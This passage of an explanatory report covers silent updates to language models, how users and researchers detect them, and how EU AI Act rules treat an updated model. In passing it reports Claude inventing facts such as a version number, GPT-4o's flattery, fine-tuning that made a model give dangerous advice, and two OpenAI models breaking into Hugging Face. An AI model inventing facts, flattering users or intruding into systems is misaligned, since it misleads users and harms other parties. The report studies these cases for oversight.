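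### What users measured

Some users tried to measure the decline themselves. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing code, give up earlier and need more correction. She estimated that its reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February.

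Cherny objected that in February Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning from users, which also removed it from the stored files, so hidden reasoning could look like missing reasoning in an analysis of those files. His objection weakens the 67% estimate but does not explain why Claude read fewer files before editing.

Anthropic's later explanation does not account for Laurenzo's dates, because late February was before any of the three changes. Cherny mentioned another possible cause. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. About five hours after his first reply, he reported on five sessions that a user had submitted, all of which had used high effort. He said Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, and had answered correctly on turns with extensive reasoning.

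Cherny suggested turning off adaptive thinking while Anthropic investigated. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the sessions still got poor results. Five sessions are too few to establish a general fault, but they suggest that the three changes Anthropic listed may not account for every complaint.

A more widely shared claim had much weaker evidence. BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark that tests whether models invent facts, announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. Researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks common to both tests, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and a single answer seemed to explain most of that fall. Anthropic therefore had to find real faults among complaints that varied widely in quality.

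### The two explanations compared

In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations. Six months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. That promise was mainly about serving, so the company had not necessarily broken it. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that its API and serving systems were unaffected, whereas in 2025 the serving faults had gone unnoticed for weeks.

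The later problems were in Claude Code. A test that sends questions straight to the API can miss such problems because it does not use Claude Code's system prompt or leave a session idle for an hour. Staff could have noticed them in their own work, but many used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. The company had already used small trial groups for server changes in 2025, so gradual release will help only if somebody can detect a slight decline in the first group. Anthropic credited users with helping it find the faults both times.

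### Ordinary bugs with unusual symptoms

Willison concludes that the models were not to blame in 2026, and most of the six changes do look like ordinary software problems. Misrouted requests, a wrong configuration and an instruction that runs on every turn instead of once could occur in any large program. Engineers could find the faulty code and correct it without retraining anything. They could also explain the cause of most of these faults much more exactly than OpenAI could explain GPT-4o's flattery.

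The symptoms were less ordinary, and Anthropic took much longer to report them than to report failures that returned errors. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began to return errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) says the company posted a notice six minutes later and the errors ended within two hours. Its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes a similar failure on 22 September, when the company posted a notice after seven minutes and the errors ended after 80. In the worst hour of August 2025, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic opened an incident about degraded quality only the following week, about a month after the fault began.

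A monitoring program can count error messages, but a worse answer from Claude doesn't produce one. Conventional software can also fail without an error message, as when a route planner with an outdated map suggests longer routes. But a tester can compare those routes with the shortest ones, whereas many requests to Claude have no single right answer.

The length limits were the least like a software bug. Anthropic intended the instruction to shorten Claude's text, and no code malfunctioned. Shortening a conventional program's on-screen messages does not normally make its calculations worse. But a language model uses the text it has written to produce the next part, so limiting that text can also restrict its reasoning. GPT-4 had similarly become much worse at counting happy numbers when it stopped writing out the steps. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's long answers make it smarter on hard problems.

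### Criticism of Anthropic's communication

Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after the first change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and many felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. He welcomed the explanation but called the month-long delay "crummy".

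Anthropic replied that it had been open with users and had documented the causes in full. That claim is most accurate for the effort setting, which Anthropic had announced from the start. The release notes for 10 April list dozens of fixes but not the one for the caching bug, so users who had complained about forgetfulness did not learn then that their complaint was justified.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) gives reasons for the suspicion, including outages, stricter usage limits and fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals. Anthropic denied that it reduces the quality of its models to cope with demand. Yet lower effort and shorter answers do save computing power, whatever the motive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who thought that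 reducing delays was a convenient excuse for deleting reasoning from idle sessions. The published evidence cannot settle what the motive was, because the same change could reduce both delays and costs.

The InfoQ article also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limits. Those instructions may have been separate from the length limits, which were all Anthropic had promised to remove. Another commenter asked the company to tell users whenever it changes the prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic promised, among other things, stricter internal control of prompt changes and a new X account to explain product decisions, but it did not commit to announcing every prompt change.

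Engineers interviewed for LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) wanted information while the problem was still happening. Rajesh Jethwa, of the consultancy Digiterre, argued that a company can acknowledge an investigation before it knows the cause. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, before it had found the caching bug. A notice then might have saved some developers from searching for the fault in their own code or prompts.

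## Undisclosed changes at 189 model endpoints in 2025

Claude's users had to judge from its answers whether something had changed. A program can also watch for undisclosed changes from outside, at very little cost. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Their method cannot identify what changed or whether the answers got worse, so developers also need their own tests and some control over when they switch models.

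### How the monitoring works

The monitoring program sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the natural logarithms of their probabilities. If the probability of the most likely token falls from 60% to 55%, most replies will still be that token, but the returned log probability will fall from −0.51 to −0.60.

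The numbers also vary a little between identical requests, because of batching and differences in hardware. The method therefore tests whether two periods differ by more than this noise:

1. The program collects the same number of responses in each period.
2. It averages each token's log probability over each period. If a response doesn't list a token, the program uses the lowest value in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.
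3. It takes the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring the sign, and averages these differences over all *n* tokens. In symbols, *S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s averages in the two periods.
4. It mixes the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two equal groups and calculates *S* again. It repeats this many times. The share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one is the *p*-value.

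Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.7, −1.2 and −3.1 in the second. The differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so *S* is 0.2. If only three of 1,000 random splits give 0.2 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003, and noise is an unlikely explanation.

### Accuracy and cost

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding random noise to the weights. They compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. One, model equality testing, compares the wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts. The other scores a model's answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a knowledge test.

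| Method | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Accuracy here is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The costs are for one response to each prompt every hour at the researchers' price for GPT-4.1.

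The accuracy ranges of the top two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the overall difference in accuracy. But log-probability tracking could reliably detect much smaller deletions, of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and half for model equality testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model.

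The monitoring project DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but its developer stopped after 40 days because running it cost $5 a day. Benchmarks can also miss quantization, in which a provider stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a quantized model may score about as well as the original, and that auditors can rarely afford enough repeated runs to tell them apart.

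### Half a million tests

Frequent testing produces many false alarms. The researchers tracked 189 endpoints for up to 120 days each, a combined total of 42.8 years. Hourly tests over that time come to about 375,000. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a change, there would be about 375 false alarms, or about 10 for every change the researchers reported. Successive tests share most of their data, so the false alarms would come in clusters, but an auditor would still have to investigate them.

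For live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule than a *p*-value cutoff. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. For example, if *S* averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would have to reach 1.5.

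If *S* followed a bell curve, chance alone would almost never push it that high, but noise on real servers may not follow one. Without assuming anything about the distribution of *S*, we can be sure only that at most one value in 145 lies at least 12 standard deviations above the average. The researchers had no independent record of what the providers had done, so they call the changes suspected.

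The strict rule also misses many changes. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' log probabilities moved by 1 on average, which is equivalent to a token's probability rising or falling by a factor of about 2.7. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but the rule could easily miss a change that small on a live endpoint. It could also miss a fault that affects few requests. If a provider sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, as Anthropic did at first in August 2025, there would be an 82% chance that none of 24 independent requests went to those servers.

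### The 37 suspected changes

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

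Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But open-weight models also had a higher rate of suspected changes, about 1.1 per year of tracking compared with about 0.3 for closed models, assuming that OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models. Although an open-weight model's published weights stay the same, the host chooses the hardware, serving software and numerical precision, and can also put a different model behind the same name.

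In June and July 2025, the researchers asked four providers about changes detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius neither confirmed nor denied any particular change and said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

At least one of the changes was probably harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text. On a Crusoe endpoint serving DeepSeek-R1, a different token became the most likely, but even that doesn't show that the model's answers got worse.

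### Endpoints that hide their probabilities

Log-probability tracking works only if the provider returns log probabilities. In a test on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output, although its own API still accepted a limit of one.

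*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the tokens a model returns. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost equally likely to come first. At the lowest temperature, a model usually returns the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between the tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model returns the same token every time.

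Suppose an unchanged model picks each of two tied tokens half the time. Three requests would return the same token by chance in a quarter of cases, so one prompt is not enough to detect a change. With five such prompts, the chance that every prompt returns the same token three times is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. The researchers used five prompts with three requests each. In their benchmark, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, whereas model equality testing reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

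They then checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI confirmed one in its changelog. On 29 January 2026, it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Although this change was disclosed, it shows that the method can detect a real replacement.

The newer method works best when the user can set the temperature to its minimum, but Google declared this setting outdated for its Gemini API in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the API version of 21 October 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*.

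A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test prompts, such as a single letter, and send them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a way to test hosts of open-weight models that is meant to be harder to evade this way.

### Fixed test sets

A developer who learns that a model has changed still has to check whether the product works. The usual way is to rerun a fixed set of requests after every change, as with regression tests for conventional software. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) calls these requests "golden query sets" and recommends them for products such as clinical research software, where a change in behaviour may require a new assessment or even a notice to the regulator.

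*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to compare two versions on such a set. The developer records the type of outcome for each request, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. The drift between the versions is the share of requests for which the type differs:

*D* = (requests with a different type of outcome) / (all requests).

If 12 of 200 responses change from an answer to a refusal or the reverse, *D* is 6%, and the developer knows which 12 requests to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements. *D* does not count a negative flip when both versions answer, so the developer must also score correctness. *RADE* recommends adding fresh requests each time, because a fixed set may not contain the kinds of request the new version fails on.

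### Output contracts

Scoring is easiest where a developer can state exactly what the output must look like. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest writing such requirements into a production contract. In one of their examples, a company that uses a model to write code requires at least 95% of its database code to pass a set of tests, all structured data to follow the required format, and no code to fail a security check. The company scores each category separately, so better database code cannot make up for broken formatting. If a new version falls below any threshold, somebody has to review it before the company adopts it.

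A general-purpose model lacks a specification, but a customer can write part of one for a single product. Such a contract would have revealed GPT-4's switch from "[yes]" to "[Yes]" in 2023, though it is much less useful for checking tone or good judgement.

The three researchers tested the idea by hand on seven Claude models. They wrote 25 prompts about login functions, data checks and structured output, and ran each three to five times. The login and database functions stayed fairly stable between models, but the structured output varied more. For instance, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information that a program would not be written to handle.

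They also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and thought this pointed to a silent change. Random variation could explain it just as well, because the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. Five passes in a row are not strong evidence of reliability, since a prompt that fails 45% of the time would still produce them about 5% of the time.

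The trial was also too small to test the thresholds in Chishti and colleagues' example. To be 95% confident that a model passes at least 95% of the time, a developer would need 59 passes without a failure. A category with eight prompts, each run five times, gives only 40 results. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and had no systematic way to decide which prompts to include.

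Another weakness is that the trial used Claude's web interface, which offered no fixed version names or control over settings and may produce different answers from the API that a company's software would use. Most of the comparisons were also between different models, not between two states of the same one. The trial therefore shows that simple contracts can reveal differences between models, but it provides little evidence about silent updates.

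### What a snapshot protects

Developers can test a new version before adopting it only if they control when they adopt it. Developers who use an alias leave that decision to the provider. For example, Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to a different model on 21 January 2026 and again on 19 May. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

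A developer can avoid this by requesting a snapshot. Microsoft's *Design to support foundation model life cycles* advises customers to turn off automatic upgrades and to keep the model version, prompt and settings together as one tested combination. Otherwise a gradual rollout might send the old prompt to the new model, an untested combination.

However, a snapshot fixes only the model version. The provider may still change the hardware or the serving software, as Anthropic did during its 2025 faults. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the moral judgements of one pinned model version in June and August. One measure of bias fell by half while a related one stayed the same. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" and advises researchers to record the date of every test.

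*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o as an evaluator. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and eight in June showed none. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a change in how the model was served could also have altered the results without new weights. Chauvin and colleagues had found no change in the same snapshot between June and December 2025, but that was before the experiment, and their rule could detect only large shifts.

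Customers usually cannot settle such questions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine use versioned names, but only five document snapshots that customers can pin, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. The name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine lets an outsider verify that the model behind an endpoint is the one described in its safety report.

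Better verification is technically possible, at least for some models. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a checksum of its contents. Contracts can also hinder verification. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be used against it. One researcher did all the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

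### When snapshots retire

Providers eventually retire snapshots, and developers have to move to another model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised versions, but previews may get only about two weeks. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. The table shows some recent cases. The newest Google dates come from the company's release notes, as copied in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

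| Model | Notice given | Takes effect | Requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Fail |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Fail |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Fail |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

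OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although both had long been in general use. A poster on its developer forum complained that the company was shutting them down "without required notice". OpenAI also scheduled its product for running evaluations to close on 30 November 2026, so developers who kept test sets there had to move those as well.

A failed request disrupts a product, but the developer soon notices it. Google's automatic routing instead keeps the product running with a different model. Google announces these replacements, but a developer who misses the notice would experience one much like a silent change. Google warns that Gemini 4 Carbon may use more reasoning than Argon on complex tasks, which can make requests slower and more expensive.

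Providers can also give very little notice. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and in its changelog for 8 October it announced both that the model was outdated and that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September, Google had said that its Gemini 2.5 models were not being phased out and would remain available until further notice, but it gave that notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro about six weeks later.

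Terms for the same model can differ between platforms. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock listed it until September. On Google's cloud platform, requests for a retired model typically return an error, according to Google's *model versions*.

### Apple's on-device model

Apple's operating systems include a language model that other companies' apps can use. The model runs on the user's device, so a provider's servers cannot change its answers from one hour to the next. But Apple's *Foundation Models updates* explains that the model changes when a person installs a new version of the system. This happened with iOS 26.4 and again with iOS 27, whose changes Apple listed in February and June 2026, respectively. Apple said both new models followed instructions better and told developers to retest their prompts.

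The user, not the app's developer, therefore decides when the update happens. Suppose an app summarises customer complaints. One user installs iOS 27 on the first day and another stays on iOS 26.4 for months, so the same app has to work with two models at once. If the app's prompt works badly with the new model, the developer cannot switch the first user back to the old one.

Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* recommends keeping a separate prompt for each model version if necessary and having the app check which system it is running on. Developers can also store prompts on a server and correct them without releasing a new version of the app. They should save the old model's outputs before the change, because Apple includes the older model only in its beta program, and developers who wait until users complain may have nothing to compare the new answers with.

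## When EU rules treat an updated model as new

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document each model and assess the risks of the most capable ones, among other duties. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, treats a model as the same model however often its provider changes it, but some changes still require a new risk assessment. The assessment concerns large-scale harm, so giving a model a web browser is much more likely to require a new assessment than making its answers more flattering or less careful.

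### The duties and a model's life cycle

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training. The Commission can designate other models that are as capable or have as much impact.

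The Act does not define when a changed model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life cycle begins with its first large training run, and the model remains the same one whatever the provider later does to it. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers continually compress, merge and retrain models, which makes it hard to say where one ends and the next begins.

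Product names make no difference under this rule. Two products with different names may legally be one model if they come from the same training run. If a provider starts again with a new run but keeps the old name, the result is a new model.

A provider must keep its documentation current and assess systemic risk throughout the model's life cycle, so it cannot avoid its duties by calling a change an update. But whether an updated model counts as new may affect its deadline. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and a model in this group would apparently keep the 2027 deadline even if its provider has since retrained it.

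The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Changes by other companies

An outside company that modifies a model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, this threshold does not apply to the original provider.

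Suppose a provider trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outside company modifying that model would become a provider itself once its own training reached a third of that amount, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a sixth as much training. For models without systemic risk, the fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

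The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A company whose modification reaches it has to document only its own changes, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the company also takes on the stricter duties and must notify the Commission.

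The computing power used to modify a model is an imperfect measure of how much the model has changed. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, though such fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the first training run, such as using more computing power for each answer. An outside company that only adds tools or lengthens the model's reasoning uses no computing power for training.

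Veale and Quintais (2026), in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, also warn of loopholes where several companies fine-tune a model in turn. If three companies each fine-tuned it with a fifth of the computing used to train the original, they would together have used 60%, but none would have passed the threshold alone.

### When a provider must assess risks again

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the detailed rules for updates. Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code. Those who don't sign must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

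Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a development has "materially undermined" the explanation. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, such as through more post-training, additional tools or more computing per answer;
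- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers a new risk assessment, the provider must finish both the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter's requirements go far beyond what the industry did before.

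Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. This could reveal the combined effect of many changes to a model that were each too small to require a report. Providers may skip a six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month.

The Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. Such a model does not need outside evaluators or six-monthly reports. To qualify, it must score no higher than the older model on quick capability tests, apart from negligible or harmless increases. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause large-scale harm, and there must be no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

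This route suits a smaller or cheaper version of a model better than it suits most updates, since providers usually want an update to score higher. It also doesn't protect customers from lost abilities, because an update that made a model worse at programming could still be similarly safe.

### Enforcement in 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

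Pressure on the Commission had already increased in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. Under the Code, providers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and such an incident can also require a new risk assessment.

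On 11 September, a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

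### Three updates under the Code

The table shows how the rules apply to three kinds of update, assuming the provider has signed the Code and the model has systemic risk.

| Update by the provider | New model? | Full risk assessment before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to a reward signal | No | Only if the provider has reason to expect a material change in risk |
| Added web browser | No | Probably |
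| Lower default reasoning effort | No | No |

A reward change like the one in GPT-4o's April 2025 update would probably not trigger the rules at first. More post-training can require an assessment, but only if the provider has reason to think the earlier explanation no longer holds. OpenAI expected users to notice little, and none of its release tests measured flattery.

An increase in flattery might not count as a systemic risk, even if the provider has measured it. The Code requires providers to consider harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or important decision-makers. Unintended flattery fits this definition poorly. But providers must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code mentions public mental health as an example. After a release, they must report serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days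 of learning that the model was involved, and a death within 10 days.

The added browser is the clearest case, because the Code names additional tools as a possible reason for a new assessment. OpenAI could hardly have called the change immaterial for ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability for biological risk. (It released the agent two weeks before the duties began.)

An outside company that connected the same model to a browser would not become a provider, because it would not have trained anything. The original provider might still have to update its report if the browser connection materially changed how people used the model. The Code also requires providers to test a model with the kinds of tools they expect it to have in products.

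When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, the change fell outside the rules because it made Claude slightly less capable, and the EU's Code of Practice is concerned with increases in computing per answer. Raising the default might count, but probably not if the provider had already tested the model at high effort. The Code of Practice requires such tests because evaluators are supposed to measure the most a model can do.

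Companies that build on a model have some protection against updates that merely make it worse. The provider must keep the documentation it gives them up to date, including the description of input and output formats, and they can complain to the AI Office if it does not. But this documentation describes the model in general terms, so it is unlikely to cover a change like GPT-4's switch from "[yes]" to "[Yes]".

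### Measuring how much a model has changed

An alternative would be to decide whether a model is new by measuring its behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* describes two ways to do this directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

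The first way compares capability profiles. Testers estimate how difficult a task the model can handle in each of four cognitive domains. They do this for both versions and add up the differences:

*d* = Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|,

where *b*ᵢ is the level in domain *i* before the change and *a*ᵢ the level after it. Adding the differences has an advantage over looking only at the largest one. If five updates each raise a different or the same level by 0.2, the total distance from the original is 1.0, so a regulator can track a series of small changes.

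The second way compares answers to individual questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement):

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The observed agreement, *o*, is the share of questions on which both versions choose the same option. (If the models' probabilities are available, the full formula uses those instead.) The expected agreement, *e*, is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. For questions with *m* options,

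*e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models.

A low κ can reveal negative flips that don't show up when two versions have equal scores. Suppose a test has 60 easy and 40 hard questions with four options each, and the old version gets 55 easy and 25 hard ones right. An update gets 12 of those wrong, three easy and nine hard, but gets 12 others right that the old version missed. Both versions are right on 68 questions and choose the same wrong option on four more, so *o* is 0.72. With both at 80% accuracy, *e* is 0.653 and κ is only 0.19.

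Another update gets ten more hard questions right and otherwise repeats the old version's answers.

| Measure | Update with swapped answers | Update with better answers to hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions right, before and after | 55 and 55 | 55 and 55 |
| Hard questions right, before and after | 25 and 25 | 25 and 35 |
| Same option as the old version | 72 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| κ | 0.19 | 0.63 |

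A comparison of capability profiles would show no change in the model with swapped answers but would show the improvement in the other model. A comparison of individual answers would show more change in the model with swapped answers, which might well cause more trouble for a customer who had tested a product on the old version.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing capability profiles to comparing answers, because a general-purpose model is defined by its range of capabilities and the results of comparing answers depend heavily on which questions are chosen. But a model can become more flattering without its capabilities changing. They suggest that a profile could also include a model's tendencies, and leave this to future work. They set no threshold for either measure because how much change makes a model new is a policy choice.

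Testing every version thoroughly is expensive, so another option is to use indirect measures, such as the cost of the change, the computing used, the amount and variety of data, and how far the weights moved. Experiments would first need to show that each measure predicts changes in behaviour. For example, researchers could store a model's weights with 8, 6 and 4 bits per number and measure its capabilities each time. This kind of compression takes hardly any computing, so a threshold based on training computing would miss it. Removing an ability is also much easier than adding one, so equal amounts of computing can have very different effects.

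A new tool or system prompt would not count as a change to the model itself under any of these measures, although training the model to use the tool would. The Code is broader because it covers a model's access to tools as well as its weights.

### How many updates deserve an assessment

In a study, The Future Society tried to estimate how often updates matter. Its researchers sorted 143 changelog entries into eight types and linked each type to sources of systemic risk named in the Act and the Code. They judged that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk and that 4.8% focused on safety and security.

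These figures are rough because the researchers classified the entries themselves, and almost any new ability could increase risk in some circumstances. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 143 entries (87 would be 60.8% and seven would be 4.9%), so the researchers may have used a different total or placed some entries in more than one category.

Some of the changes were also product launches. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* gives the release of Google's Gemini app on iPhones as an example of an update that should require a comprehensive assessment. Releasing an app doesn't change the model, but it brings the model to more people, and the Code treats the number of users as a possible source of risk. So the share of entries that changed a model in a risky way is probably lower than 61.1%.

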